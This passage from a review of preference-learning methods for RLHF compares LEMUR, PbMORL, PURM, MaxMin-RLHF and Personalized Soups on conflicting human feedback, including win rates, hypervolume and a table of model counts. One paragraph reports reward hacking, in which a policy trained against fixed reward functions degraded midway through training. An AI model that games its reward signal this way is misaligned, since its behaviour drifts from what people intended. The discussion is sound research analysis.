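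LEMUR was tested on three simulated control tasks and a robot arm that closes a drawer. Two scripted teachers scored behaviour by different goals, such as fast running and low energy use. LEMUR came closest to matching an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards. Agents trained on pooled comparisons or on the average of the separately learned rewards made no progress, possibly because opposite preferences cancel out. If one teacher rewards speed and the other penalises it, the average reward hardly depends on speed and gives the agent little to learn from.

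The scoring favoured LEMUR over these two simpler agents because Adikari and colleagues recorded, for each teacher, the best result among all the policies a method produced, and the simpler agents had only one policy each. As the running example showed, letting each group pick its own reply works better than sending everyone reply C, but a developer who can deploy only one policy has to choose among the policies.

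A fairer comparison is with PbMORL, an earlier method that also trains six policies but learns one reward model from pooled feedback. The researchers measured hypervolume, which rises as the policies do better on both objectives and cover more of the tradeoff. On one task, LEMUR scored 3.67 million and PbMORL scored 2.27 million. On the other three, the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other. LEMUR's policies were also more evenly spread on average in all four tasks. The benefit of separate reward functions is therefore clear on only one of the four tasks.

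LEMUR learned adequate policies from 260 comparisons per teacher, although the standard setting used 3,900. It coped reasonably well when the researchers reversed up to 15% of the labels, and with three or four teachers it still performed close to the agent trained on true rewards. In a small test with people, two of the researchers acted as the teachers and gave 200 comparisons each.

### Comparing the results

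None of these experiments trained separate policies on a single score, a spread and a set of functions using the same conflicting data, so their results are hard to compare. PURM's best policy won 54.7% of comparisons against GPT-4o's answers, with a language model as judge. The merged policies won 55.0% against ordinary RLHF, with crowdworkers judging by a stated set of preferences. We can't tell from these similar figures which method satisfies more people.

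PURM offers the most direct evidence of higher average quality, because Sun and colleagues trained the same policy with a single score and with PURM. But a single judge's win rate doesn't show how the gain was divided between groups, and the penalty may have removed good replies that only some people like. The evidence about the worst-off group comes from training on sets of reward functions, mostly with artificial groups whose membership or preferences the researchers chose.

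All the experiments on variety used a single score. Switching to PURM wouldn't prevent the loss of variety, because its penalised reward is still one number, and training can still turn a slightly higher reward for one reply into a near-certainty that the policy gives that reply. Halpern and colleagues' calibrated ensembles reproduced divided votes better than a single all-or-nothing reward did, but they evaluated the ensemble's predictions, not the variety of a trained policy's replies.

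Reward hacking can affect sets too. In one of LEMUR's control tasks, a rival method with fixed reward functions improved until midway through training, then steadily got worse. Adikari and colleagues attribute the decline to reward functions that no longer fitted the behaviour the policy had learned. Updating the reward model during training may therefore matter as much as the kind of output it gives.

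The methods also differ in how many models a developer has to train.

| Method | Reward models | Policies | Source of the conflicting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 1 | 1 | Any pooled comparisons |
| Ensemble penalty | 5 in Sun and colleagues' test | 1 | Public preference data |
| PURM | 1, with two outputs | 1 | Public preference data |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 1 per group | 1 | Constructed groups |
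| Personalized Soups | 1 per preference | 1 per preference, then merged | GPT-4 with written instructions |
| LEMUR | 1 per teacher | 6 | Scripted teachers, plus two researchers |

Simulated groups make the results easier to measure because the researchers know what each group wants. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, which preferred replies of 20 to 35, 40 to 60 or 60 to 90 words. The raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. Real annotators rarely divide into such distinct groups. The same person may want a short answer to one question and a long one to the next, and a method that works well with fixed groups might treat that person as inconsistent.
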